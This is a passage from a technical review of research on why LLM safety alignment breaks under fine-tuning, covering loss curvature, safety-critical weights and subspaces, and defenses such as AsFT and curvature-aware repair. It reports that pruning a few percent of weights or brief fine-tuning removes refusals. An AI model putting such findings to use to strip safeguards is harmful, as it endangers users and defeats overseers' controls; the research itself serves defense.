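This cannot be the whole explanation, because almost every random direction is also nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction, and random directions are mostly safe. Dangerous directions may often be perpendicular to it, but that does little to identify them. Yang and colleagues point out that their random directions were less close to perpendicular, with a similarity of about 0.0085, but both of their figures are close to zero. The 0.0085 is also about 900 times the typical similarity between two random directions in seven billion dimensions, which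 is about 0.00001 by a formula that Peng and colleagues give. This gap suggests that Yang and colleagues compared much smaller pieces of the model.

Their training method, AsFT, still worked well. It adds a penalty to the loss proportional to the squared length of the component of the weight change perpendicular to the alignment direction. In one set of tests, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 1,000 examples, most of them for sorting news articles by topic and up to 20 percent of them harmful. On average, 21.5 percent of answers were unsafe after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.1 percent after AsFT, which also gave slightly higher accuracy on the news task. When they penalized movement along the alignment direction instead, the share of unsafe answers stayed high.

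AsFT may work for a simpler reason than the one Yang and colleagues give. If the alignment direction is a single direction among billions, penalizing movement perpendicular to it is almost the same as penalizing how far the weights move overall. Kim and colleagues found that a standard distance penalty barely helped, but their penalty may have been weaker than AsFT's. Yang and colleagues did not compare AsFT with a plain distance penalty. The closest method they tested was Lisa, which limits how far the weights drift as part of a more complicated procedure, and it reduced unsafe answers only to 14.5 percent.

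A variant of AsFT tests more directly whether safety depends on a few sensitive directions. It estimates the harmful direction from harmful data and steers fine-tuning away from it, leaving the other directions free. Across five training runs of different lengths, this reduced the average share of unsafe answers from 14.8 to 9.0 percent, while the main version of AsFT reduced it to 3.2 percent. Either the estimate missed many of the sensitive directions, or much of the main version's benefit comes from limiting how far the weights move overall.

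### What a wide basin guarantees

Chen and colleagues prove that a wide basin limits the damage from any fine-tuning, including an attacker's. The guarantee applies to a noise-averaged model. Let S(θ) be a benchmark score between 0 and 1 for a model with weights θ, and let G(θ) be the average score after adding independent random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. If fine-tuning moves the weights by a total distance D, then

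G(after) ≥ G(before) − D / (σ√(2π)) ≈ G(before) − D / (2.5σ).

The proof works because averaging over the noise smooths out abrupt changes in the score. The noisy copies of the model form a cloud around its weights, and fine-tuning shifts the center of the cloud by D. If D is much smaller than σ, the old and new clouds overlap almost completely, so the average score can change only a little, even if the score itself drops from 1 to 0 somewhere inside them.

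However, the formula is informative only for very short distances. No score can fall by more than 1, and the formula allows a drop that large once D reaches about 2.5σ. Chen and colleagues also give a sharper bound, but it weakens almost as quickly. If the noise-averaged model starts with a score of 0.9, this bound guarantees at least 0.61 after a movement of σ and at least 0.24 after 2σ.

For Qwen 2.5 7B, Chen and colleagues use σ = 0.003, a noise level at which the model keeps an average safety score of at least 0.9. At that level, the simple bound covers movements of up to about 0.0075 across the whole model. By the formula for AdamW's step size, one step of full fine-tuning with a learning rate of 0.00001 can move seven billion weights by 0.84, more than a hundred times as far. Kim and colleagues' fine-tuned models moved by up to about 6. For the bound to cover that distance, the noise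 would need a standard deviation of about 2.4 per weight, roughly a hundred times the size of a typical weight, and no model would work with that much noise.

The guarantee covers weight changes only up to 2.5σ in length, although the noise itself has a total length of about 84,000σ in seven billion dimensions. The noise is spread across every direction, so it moves the weights by only about σ along any single one. It can therefore smooth out a sharp drop in safety along that direction only over a distance of about σ. A guarantee against all fine-tuning has to hold in the worst direction, so the noise's total length does not extend it.

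The guarantee also does not cover the original model, whose safety may drop sharply after a small change to its weights. Chen and colleagues suggest adding fresh noise to the weights before the model answers, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can skip that step.

A wider basin might still help in practice, even where the proof gives no guarantee. Chen and colleagues designed the GO optimizer to widen basins. At each step, it adds random noise to the weights, computes the gradient at the noisy point, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This trains the region around the current weights. They used it to train a 127-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch, with noise of 0.01 per weight. The model learned more slowly at first but largely caught up. After training, it tolerated noise better than models trained with the other methods they tried, and it lost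 the least of its earlier ability when they fine-tuned it on Alpaca.

Chen and colleagues infer from this that, in practice, well-meant fine-tuning should do no more damage than random noise. That may hold for general ability in a small model, but it does not seem to hold for safety. Their own tests on Qwen showed a narrower basin along the Alpaca direction than along a random one, and Kim and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals at distances where noise did not. The small GPT-2 model had no safety training, so the experiment cannot show whether a wider basin would protect refusals.

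## Is safety held in a few weights or directions separate from general ability?

Safety is partly separate from general ability. Researchers have found small sets of weights whose removal damages a model's ability to refuse harmful requests more than its other abilities. But nobody has found a group of directions that affects only safety, and the main directions in which safety training moves the weights also help a model learn mathematics. These findings are compatible because a weight can be necessary for refusals and also contribute to other abilities.

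### Weights that refusals need

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched two Llama 2 chat models for weights that matter for safety but not for general ability, or utility. They used one dataset of harmful requests with refusals and another of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. On each dataset, they gave every weight w an importance score,

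importance = average of |w × ∂L/∂w|,

where L is the loss on one example. To first order, the quantity inside the bars is the size of the change in loss when w is set to zero. Wei and colleagues then took the weights with high safety scores and discarded those that also had high utility scores.

They did something similar with directions, which they call ranks. For each weight matrix, they found the output directions that carry most of the signal when the model refuses, and those that carry most of it when the model gives ordinary answers. They then removed the part of the matrix that contributed to the refusal directions but was perpendicular to the ordinary ones.

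Removing fewer than 3 percent of the weights raised the smaller model's ASR from zero to nearly 100 percent. Its average accuracy on six ordinary tasks, originally 58 percent, stayed above 50 percent. Guessing would score about 38 percent, because three of the tasks have two possible answers and three have four, so a drop to 50 percent would remove about two-fifths of the model's advantage over guessing. Removing directions instead of weights separated safety from general ability more cleanly in one case, with an ASR of 71 percent and accuracy still at 58 percent.

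The weights that matter most for refusals also matter for general ability, so Wei and colleagues had to subtract the utility weights to isolate those specific to safety. When they skipped this step and removed the weights with the highest safety scores, the model stopped refusing, but its accuracy fell to about 35 percent, no better than guessing. Removing only the most important refusal direction from each matrix cut accuracy to 38 percent.

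If fine-tuning removed refusals by changing these weights, freezing the weights should help preserve them. Wei and colleagues froze much larger sets of top-scoring safety weights and fine-tuned the model on 10, 50 or 100 Alpaca examples. The table gives the resulting attack success rate (ASR).

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
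| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped noticeably only when fine-tuning used ten examples. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. A simpler explanation is that changing the unfrozen weights is enough to undo the safety behavior. If the harmful part of an update were spread evenly over all the weights, freezing 67 percent of them would still leave 57 percent of its length, and further training could make up the difference. Other groups report that freezing the parts they identified preserves safety, so the result may depend on the method and the data.

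### Weights that harmful answers need

A model also needs certain weights to write a harmful answer once it has stopped refusing. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for these weights in Llama and Qwen models. They used a similar score but kept its sign to select weights that make harmful answers more likely, and again excluded weights important for ordinary instructions.

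Setting 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of the weights to zero (about 40,000 to 80,000 weights in an eight-billion-parameter model) sharply reduced harmful answers, even when other methods had disabled the model's refusals. Zeroing random weights of similar size did not have this effect, and neither did zeroing the weights ranked just below the chosen ones. Most other abilities changed little, but the models followed instructions less reliably and refused more harmless questions, such as requests for financial advice.

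Two further results suggest that the separation is real and that training helps create it. Orgad and colleagues could not separate factual knowledge from other abilities with the same method, so the method does not find a separable mechanism everywhere. They also compared successive versions of OLMo 3 7B during its training. Before preference training, most of the apparent separation came from refusals and disappeared when the team disabled them. After that stage, pruning could weaken harmful answers as well as make the model refuse.

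Refusing and writing harmful answers were also largely separable, since removing the weights for one left the other mostly intact. "Safety" therefore covers at least two mechanisms. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly cautions that local components for refusal do not mean that safety as a whole is "merely an appended filter".

These results do not show that the small set of weights contains the whole mechanism. When Orgad and colleagues kept only those weights and set the rest to zero, the model collapsed. In models with those weights removed, fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers. A model may therefore need particular weights to produce harmful answers but learn to do so without them after more training.

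### Do different datasets identify the same weights?

If a model had a fixed safety region, different collections of harmful requests should lead to roughly the same weights. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested this with ten datasets and four published methods for finding such regions, including the one from Wei and colleagues. They measured overlap by dividing the number of weights shared by all ten regions by the number in at least one.

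For one setting of the importance score on Llama 2 7B, the overlap fell from 0.29 to 0.18 after Li and colleagues removed the utility weights. The overlap also fell for the other methods. They could not reproduce one method, which looks for whole safety layers. They conclude that current methods do not reliably find a stable region that is independent of the dataset.

The overlap is still far greater than chance, and this measure can be low even when the regions share most of their weights. If every region contained the same core and its remaining weights appeared in no other region, an overlap of 0.29 would mean that the core makes up 80 percent of each region, and an overlap of 0.18 would mean 69 percent. These are upper limits, because the core must be smaller if some of the remaining weights appear in several regions. The results rule out identical regions but are consistent with a substantial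 shared core.

Using the importance scores, Li and colleagues found that datasets about more similar harms tended to yield more similar sets of weights. But Orgad and colleagues found that removing weights identified from one type of harm, such as malware, also reduced answers about other types, such as hate speech. Different harms can depend on a common mechanism even if the weights identified for each don't match exactly.

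### Directions that safety shares with mathematics

Several proposed defenses assume that safety lies in a subspace (a group of directions and all their combinations) that fine-tuning could avoid or restore. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion parameters.

They started from the alignment update, the same change from base model to safety-trained model that defines AsFT's alignment direction. For each weight matrix, it can be written as

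W_aligned − W_base = UΣVᵀ,

where the columns of U are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the change lies along them. If U_k contains the first k columns, then P_k = U_kU_kᵀ is the projection that keeps whatever lies along those directions and discards the rest.

Ponkshe and colleagues then fine-tuned each safety-trained model separately on 20,000 mathematics problems and on 4,000 harmful questions and answers. They projected the weight changes with P_k and added only the projected part back to the model. If the main directions of the alignment update were specific to safety, keeping only those directions should preserve much of what the model learned from the harmful data but little of what it learned from the mathematics problems.

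The experiment compared the main directions with two random controls of the same size. One control used randomly selected directions from the same alignment update, and the other used directions from a random matrix. The table shows the results of keeping half the directions. Mathematics scores are accuracy on GSM8K, and harm scores run from 1 to 5.

| Model | Math, before and after | Math, main half | Math, random halves | Harm, before and after | Harm, main half | Harm, random halves |
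|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13%, 36% | 25% | 23%, 22% | 2.80, 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.37, 3.34 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20%, 30% | 26% | 25%, 25% | 1.74, 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.09, 2.15 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 47%, 61% | 55% | 53%, 53% | 1.55, 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.78, 1.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 61%, 72% | 65% | 64%, 64% | 1.47, 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.62, 1.66 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74%, 81% | 76% | 74%, 75% | 1.30, 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.53, 1.48 |

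The main directions preserved both kinds of learning better than the controls did, even though they held about the same share of each update's squared length. But the differences are often small. In mathematics they are one to three points, and with about 1,300 test questions, sampling error alone is more than a point for most of these scores. When Ponkshe and colleagues kept a quarter of the directions instead of half, the main directions did four or five points better in the smallest Llama model but one point worse in the largest Qwen model.

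The differences in harm scores are more convincing, and they cast some doubt on the claim that these directions amplify useful and harmful learning "equally". In Llama 2 7B, the main half preserved 52 percent of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 21 to 25 percent for the random halves. For mathematics, the main half preserved 60 percent of the gain and the random halves 50 percent. Two of the Qwen models show a similar pattern. The main directions may matter more for safety than for mathematics, though they clearly affect both.

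### Can projection remove the harmful part?

Ponkshe and colleagues also tried the opposite operation, removing the part of the fine-tuning update that lay along the main alignment directions. They fine-tuned the models on data made up of 20 percent harmful examples and 80 percent mathematics problems. Removing the main directions reduced harmfulness, but it also reduced accuracy in mathematics. Harmfulness fell at about the same rate as when they removed random directions, and accuracy fell more. A defense that filters out the main directions would therefore have no advantage over one that filters out random ones.

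To look for a safety subspace elsewhere, they measured how much the main directions of different updates overlap. With Q₁ and Q₂ as matrices whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning two subspaces, their measure is

overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂),

where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of dimensions and the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. The overlap is zero for perpendicular subspaces and one when one contains the other. Two random 100-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space would have an overlap of about 0.024.

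All the updates overlapped more than chance would predict, and the harmful fine-tuning update overlapped most with the mathematics update. If safety had its own subspace, one might expect the harmful update to overlap most with the alignment update, which it partly undoes. The harmful and mathematics updates may have overlapped most because both started from the same model and used the same training recipe, while the developers' safety training was much more extensive.

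The models' activations showed no clear separation either. Harmful and mathematical prompts produced activations in overlapping directions, and the activations from two sets of harmful prompts did not always overlap more with each other than with those from mathematical prompts. The main findings also held when Ponkshe and colleagues projected one layer at a time in a Qwen model, and when they safety-trained a small Llama model with a different method.

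### How far does the evidence against a safety subspace go?

The alignment update is an imperfect stand-in for safety because developers train models to follow instructions and solve problems as well as to refuse. Its main directions therefore probably affect more than refusals. Ponkshe and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by training two base Llama models only on examples labeled safe, but the trained models still had harm scores of 3.41 and 3.54 out of 5, so they had learned little safety for the experiment to locate.

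Their method could also miss a small safety-specific subspace. It ranks directions by how far training moved the weights along them, but a short movement along a stiff direction can affect refusals more than a long movement along a sloppy one. The results are good evidence that the largest changes from safety training are not specific to safety, but weaker evidence that no safety-specific directions exist.

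An earlier version had a broader title, *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*. The word "linearly" in the new title matters because Ponkshe and colleagues did not test nonlinear structures. They accept that adding or removing a direction in a model's internal signals can control refusals, and deny only that such a direction is a safety subspace that fine-tuning leaves in place and other abilities do not use.

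A safety subspace may also exist but be hard to find in the original coordinates. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) argues this using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal signals in terms of many features, only a few of which are active at once. According to its proof, one can recover a safety subspace almost exactly from these features, while identifying it directly always leaves some error. But the proof assumes that certain features are relevant to safety, and does not show whether other abilities also depend on them.

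### Necessity, sensitivity and exclusive use

The results of Wei and colleagues and those of Ponkshe and colleagues agree where their methods are most alike, though they seem to conflict. Ponkshe and colleagues removed the main alignment directions without first excluding what ordinary tasks use, and found that this damaged performance in mathematics. Wei and colleagues also damaged general ability when they skipped that step. They separated safety from utility only after excluding the weights and directions most important for ordinary tasks.

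The two groups also tested different properties. A weight is necessary for refusals if removing it makes the model stop refusing. Refusals are sensitive to a weight if a small change to it affects them strongly. A weight is exclusive to refusals if no change to it affects anything else. The same definitions apply to sets of weights and directions.

Three invented weights show how these properties can occur separately. The losses are calculated with the quadratic formula, and removing a weight means setting it to zero.

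| | Weight A | Weight B | Weight C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 3 | 0.003 | 0.3 |
| Curvature for refusals | 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| Curvature for ordinary tasks | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Rise in refusal loss if removed | 2.25 | 0.0002 | 2.25 |
| Rise in refusal loss if moved by 0.3 | 0.02 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

Refusals depend on weight A but are not very sensitive to changes in it. They are very sensitive to changes in weight B, but it is so close to zero that removing it has almost no effect. Refusals depend on weight C and are sensitive to changes in it, and removing it adds only 0.02 to the loss on ordinary tasks, so a pruning experiment could easily classify it as a safety weight. But ordinary tasks also depend on weight C, because moving it by 3 would add 2.25 to their loss.

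Real models probably contain many weights like C. Removing a weight tests only one change, from its current value to zero, while fine-tuning can move the weight any distance in either direction. Wei and colleagues' importance score multiplies the slope of the loss by the weight's size, so a small weight can score low even if refusals are very sensitive to it.

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, measured sensitivity more directly. They trained a simple classifier to tell safe answers from unsafe ones using a model's internal signals, then ranked neurons by how closely their output directions matched the classifier's. The most damaging changes to the top-ranked neurons, fewer than 0.5 percent of the total, accounted for more than 80 percent of the worst-case rise in the loss on safety preferences, while changes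 to the same number of random neurons accounted for much less. This is strong evidence that sensitivity is concentrated, but a harmful change to these neurons could also damage ordinary abilities.

Refusals can depend on directions that are sloppy for the average loss only if moving the weights along those directions affects refusals but barely affects ordinary tasks. The weights involved don't have to be necessary for refusals, because fine-tuning can damage refusals without setting any weight to zero. They also don't have to be used only for refusals. A direct test would compare the loss curvature for refusals with that for ordinary text along the same directions.

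## Is safety stiff or sloppy when curvature is measured on refusals?

Curvature measured on refusals shows a few stiff directions, but further safety training makes even those look flat. This flatness is misleading because when a model is almost certain to refuse, small weight changes barely affect the loss, but a larger change can still make the model comply. It is unknown whether the directions that are stiff for refusals are sloppy for the average loss. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published curvature measurements for both refusals and the average loss on the same model.

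### A few directions hold much of the safety curvature

Yitong Guo, Xiaoyi Chen and colleagues report the most detailed measurements of this kind in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They used 100 harmful requests paired with refusals and, for comparison, 100 science questions from the SciQ dataset paired with correct answers. For each weight matrix in a Llama model, they computed one empirical Fisher matrix from the refusals and another from the science answers. They call the largest eigenvalue of each Fisher matrix the sharpness of the weight matrix on that set.

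In the baseline model, the top direction of each matrix accounted for 49 percent of the measured safety curvature on average, compared with 27 percent for the science questions. The top five directions accounted for 66 percent for safety and 52 percent for science. The gap was widest in the second-to-last layer, where the top direction accounted for 72 percent for safety and 22 percent for science.

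These percentages are shares of the 64 largest eigenvalues, not of the whole spectrum. An empirical Fisher built from 100 examples has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so any task would look concentrated in a matrix with tens of millions of weights, and the difference between the two tasks is more informative than either percentage.

Part of that difference may arise because refusals are worded more alike than answers to science questions, so their gradients probably point in more similar directions. If all 100 gradients had the same length and the same cosine similarity to one another, a top share of 49 percent would imply a similarity of about 0.37, and a top share of 27 percent would imply about 0.18. A control with equally repetitive harmless answers would show how much of the concentration is specific to safety, but Guo and colleagues did not report one.

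### Why a confident model looks flat

Guo and colleagues then gave the model extra safety training on about 10,000 harmful requests, with refusals written by GPT-4o. The attack success rate on Qi and colleagues' harmful requests fell to zero, and the largest safety eigenvalues fell about a hundredfold in most layers. The paper describes the resulting geometry as "flatter and more stable". The smaller eigenvalues show that it is flatter, but it doesn't follow that it is more stable.

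The earlier two-answer classifier can model the choice between refusing and complying. Its single weight is the log-odds of refusing, also called the logit. As the probability p of refusing rises above 0.5, the curvature p(1 − p) shrinks, and the empirical Fisher (1 − p)² shrinks much faster.

| Probability of refusing | Logit | Curvature | Empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
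| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

The logit in each row is also how far it has to fall before the model is as likely to comply as to refuse. This distance roughly triples as the refusal probability rises from 0.9 to 0.999, so the more confident model is somewhat harder to break. But the curvature falls by a factor of 90 and the empirical Fisher by a factor of 10,000, so both greatly exaggerate the improvement.

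Now suppose that fine-tuning lowers the logit by 7 in the model that refuses with probability 0.999. The quadratic formula predicts a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model of

½ × 0.001 × 7² ≈ 0.02,

which would be a negligible change. The true divergence is 0.73, because the probability of refusing falls to 0.48. With the empirical Fisher in place of the curvature, the prediction would be 0.00002, about 30,000 times too small.

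The same problem applies to the weights. If the logit changes at a constant rate s as the weights move along some direction, the curvature along that direction is s²p(1 − p). A low value can mean that s is small, so the direction hardly affects refusals, or that p is close to 1, which is called saturation.

For example, s = 7 with p = 0.999 and s = 0.44 with p = 0.5 both give a curvature of about 0.049, but the first direction is far more dangerous. Moving one unit in the harmful direction cuts the probability of refusing from 0.999 to 0.48 in the first case, but only from 0.5 to 0.39 in the second.

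This kind of saturation occurs in real networks. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) describes classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, including one that only distinguished airplanes from automobiles. Near the end of training, the largest Hessian eigenvalue fell, so the networks looked flatter. But the largest eigenvalue kept rising for a matrix that omits the p(1 − p) factor and so measures only how sensitive the outputs are to the weights. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) argues on theoretical grounds that sharpness should shrink simply because the training loss does.

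Saturation can also mislead a defense. Elastic weight consolidation is a method for learning new tasks without forgetting old ones. It adds a penalty to the loss,

(λ/2) × Σ Ωᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²,

where Ωᵢ is the importance of weight i for the old task and λ sets the overall strength. The usual measure of importance is the weight's average squared gradient, its diagonal entry in the empirical Fisher. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, point out that this gradient vanishes when the model is confidently right, so the method barely protects what the model has learned best.

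To fix this, Liu and Chang flip the sign of every logit while computing the importance. In the example with p = 0.999, this would raise the squared error from 0.000001 to 0.998. The change improved results on image classification and on instruction tuning for models that handle images and text, but they did not test it on refusals.

### Did safety training make refusals more robust?

Guo and colleagues' measurements fell a hundredfold. In the two-answer example, the empirical Fisher would fall by the same factor if safety training raised the probability of refusing from 0.9 to 0.99. The true curvature would fall only ninefold, and the distance to an even chance of complying would about double.

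The choice of data makes this explanation more plausible. The 100 requests came from the safety training dataset, which the model had trained on for five passes. It had probably learned many of those refusals very well, so its gradients on them would be small even if training had changed its refusals to other requests much less.

The theory in their appendix uses the true Fisher, but their measurements use the empirical Fisher. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, show that the empirical Fisher may not capture curvature at all. They also warn that many papers call it "the Fisher", which makes the switch easy to miss.

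### Sharpness returns to the last layer

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-trained model on 100 Alpaca examples and measured sharpness again. The safety sharpness of the MLP's output matrix rose by a factor of 11.2 in the last layer but continued to fall in the middle layers. Sharpness on the science questions rose by a factor of only 1.2 in the last layer.

They conclude that refusals depend on a narrow route from the model's recognition of a harmful request to its output, and that fine-tuning disrupts this route by making it sharper. Saturation could explain some of the rise in sharpness. In the two-answer example, the empirical Fisher rises by a factor of 11.2 when the probability of refusing falls from 0.99 to 0.967. But the error at the output feeds into the gradients of every layer, so a loss of confidence alone should raise sharpness everywhere. Sharpness kept falling in the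 middle layers, which suggests that something specific to the last layer also changed.

The order of events makes it harder to treat sharpness as the cause of the lost refusals. The quadratic formula predicts the effect of fine-tuning from the curvature at the starting point, where the measured safety curvature was low. Guo and colleagues found the higher curvature only after fine-tuning on the 100 examples had already weakened refusals, so it may be a consequence of that loss.

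The comparison with science questions also has a weakness. The 1.2 comes from a different model, which was trained on science questions instead of refusals before it was trained on the same 100 Alpaca examples. That model's accuracy on the questions fell from 90.9 to 77.4 percent, so its error rate rose about two and a half times while its sharpness hardly changed. A small rise in sharpness evidently doesn't guarantee that an ability has survived.

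### How much did the model lose?

Fine-tuning on Alpaca severely reduced refusals, but it also reduced general knowledge more than the paper's summary suggests. Guo and colleagues tested two safety-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one with 256 extra safety examples and one with about 10,000. Before fine-tuning, both had an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, and their MMLU scores were 66.5 and 63.1 percent. The table shows the results after fine-tuning.

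| Safety examples | Method | ASR after 100 | ASR after 5,000 | MMLU after 100 | MMLU after 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | Full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 74.8% | 52.5% | 30.6% |
| 256 | ASAM | 77.6% | 67.3% | 56.2% | 31.9% |
| 256 | LoRA | 24.5% | 58.8% | 67.5% | 64.5% |
| 10,000 | Full fine-tuning | 59.6% | 67.6% | 47.2% | 27.6% |
| 10,000 | ASAM | 42.1% | 49.4% | 53.2% | 35.8% |
| 10,000 | LoRA | 11.0% | 31.2% | 65.3% | 63.2% |

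Full fine-tuning on 100 examples lowered the two models' MMLU scores by 14 and 16 points, roughly a third and two-fifths of their advantage over guessing. After 5,000 examples, they did little better than chance. As with the released model, LoRA separated the loss of safety from the loss of general ability more clearly. With LoRA, 100 examples raised the ASR to 24.5 and 11.0 percent, while MMLU rose slightly.

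An ASR of zero was a poor indicator of robustness. The version trained on 256 extra safety examples was safer than the released model at first but less safe after the same fine-tuning, with an ASR of 85.7 percent compared with 75.4 percent. The extra training may have made the model more confident on familiar requests without moving it much farther from compliance.

Adaptive sharpness-aware minimization (ASAM), which steers training toward flat regions of the loss, helped only moderately in the Llama models. It did better in a Qwen model with 256 safety examples. With ASAM, that model's ASR was 18.7 percent after 100 Alpaca examples, compared with 72.4 percent after ordinary full fine-tuning, and 52.1 percent after 5,000 examples. Guo and colleagues attribute the benefits of ASAM and LoRA to less sharpening near the output, but for these runs they report only ASR and benchmark scores, not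 curvature. ASAM flattens the loss on its training data, here Alpaca, and this need not flatten the loss on refusals.

The collapse occurred with more than one kind of safety training and on more than one test. A Llama model trained to refuse with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, went from an attack success rate of zero to 67.0 percent after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. On StrongREJECT requests, the version trained on 10,000 safety examples fell from 90.5 percent safe answers to 47.0 percent after fine-tuning. The released model had scored 44.8 percent on that test, so fine-tuning removed most of the gain from the extra safety training.

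Guo and colleagues also compared refusals with two narrow skills, answering the science questions and recalling facts from news articles, which is fairer than a comparison with broad benchmarks. The Llama model's score on the news facts fell from 46.2 to 39.8, and both skills declined far less than refusals did. However, the released Llama model already had both skills, scoring 92.6 percent on the science questions and 44.6 on the news facts, while the extra refusals were newly learned. Recently learned behavior in general might therefore be fragile.

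### Harmless examples with little conflict

Guo and colleagues tested whether the collapse occurred because a few of the 100 examples happened to push the weights toward harmful answers. They ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients matched a gradient from explicitly harmful data, then trained on the 100 that matched least. The ASR still reached 53 to 55 percent in the three Llama versions, compared with 63 to 83 percent for random examples.

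A different ranking method worked less well, reducing the attack success rate in two versions but raising it in the third from 63.4 to 70.6 percent. Avoiding conflicting examples can reduce the damage, but it never came close to preventing it in these experiments.

### Is the ability to refuse still there?

Fine-tuning seems to leave much of the mechanism for refusing in place. Guo and colleagues looked for it with a logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the internal state after each layer and shows which words would be most likely if the model stopped there. They compared the strongest refusal word with the strongest compliance word at the start of the answer. In the safety-trained model, refusal pulled ahead in the late layers. After fine-tuning, the refusal signal still grew from layer to layer, but the compliance signal grew earlier and ended up stronger.

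The next experiment used activation patching, which copies an internal state from one model into another while both process the same request. Copying the last layer's state from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9 percent of the original margin between refusal and compliance. Copying the fine-tuned model's state into the safety-trained one removed the refusals.

This is weaker evidence about the last layer than it seems. The model computes its next word directly from the state after the last layer, so replacing that state replaces almost everything that determines the word. The patch would work nearly as well if all the damage had happened in earlier layers. The experiment mainly shows that fine-tuning did little to the final output step. Patches at earlier layers are more informative, and their effect grew with depth, which suggests that the difference between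 the models accumulates across layers.

Ten safety examples repaired the models after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, bringing the ASR back to zero, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. This fits the saturation example, because the gradient on a refusal is largest when the model no longer gives it, so the first few training steps can have a large effect. But a model that refused everything would also have an ASR of zero, and Guo and colleagues did not report how often the repaired models refused harmless requests. One repaired Llama model also lost 10.6 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

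Even without any training, starting the model's answer with a phrase like "I'm sorry" lowered the ASR from 85.7 to 34.9 percent in one version and from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in the other. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the model still represents what it needs for safety. The drop could also reflect ordinary language modeling, since text that begins with an apology usually continues with a refusal.

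### Does fine-tuning move safety to less influential regions?

In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Thong Bach and colleagues also argue that safety survives fine-tuning, but in their account it has "shifted to less influential regions of the parameter space". If that were right, fine-tuning would turn stiff safety directions into sloppy ones.

The evidence comes from comparing six models before and after fine-tuning on Dolly. The correlation between the two versions' losses on individual texts ranged from 0.77 to 0.995 for harmful requests. For ordinary instructions, no correlation exceeded 0.55 and most were below 0.3.

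They also moved the weights of a Llama 3 model over a grid, along two directions built from its gradients, and compared the curvature of the loss surface before and after fine-tuning. By their measure, the surface changed by 1.46 percent for harmful content and 20.37 percent for ordinary instructions. After LoRA fine-tuning, the changes were 12.79 and 71.98 percent, respectively.

These results don't show that safety moved, because the loss measures how well the model predicts harmful content, not whether it refuses. A model can assign the same probability to the words of a request while changing its reply from a refusal to an answer. Bach and colleagues also didn't measure whether the directions that refusals depend on had become less influential.

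The losses are also strangely high. The Llama 3 model had an average loss of about 8.5 on harmful texts before fine-tuning and 8.1 afterward, compared with less than 2 on ordinary instructions. If these are averages per token, a loss of 8.5 means the model typically gave each token a probability of about 1 in 5,000, which is very low for plain English. The test's format may have raised the loss both before and after fine-tuning, which could by itself produce a high correlation.

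### Restoring refusals along sloppy directions

The repair method in the same paper is more relevant to the question of stiff and sloppy directions. Bach and colleagues wanted to raise the loss on harmful examples without disturbing what the model had learned from Dolly. They changed the weights in proportion to

H⁻¹g,

where g is the gradient of the loss on the harmful examples and H is the Hessian on the data to preserve. Multiplying by H⁻¹ divides the step along each eigenvector by its curvature. If g is equally strong along two directions with curvatures of 100 and 0.1, the step is a thousand times longer along the second. The method therefore favors directions that are sloppy for the preserved data.

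The table shows the share of harmful answers on AdvBench and accuracy on GSM8K for the original, fine-tuned and repaired models. The harmful examples used for the repair came from a different collection.

| Model | Harmful: original | Fine-tuned | Repaired | GSM8K: original | Fine-tuned | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 25.5% | 3.0% | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.0% | 24.7% | 1.5% | 76.4% | 60.2% | 75.1% |
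| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 0.0% | 20.1% | 19.6% | 22.1% |

The average loss on Dolly rose by only 0.1 to 0.2, which suggests that refusals can change a lot while the weights move mainly along directions that matter little for a harmless dataset.

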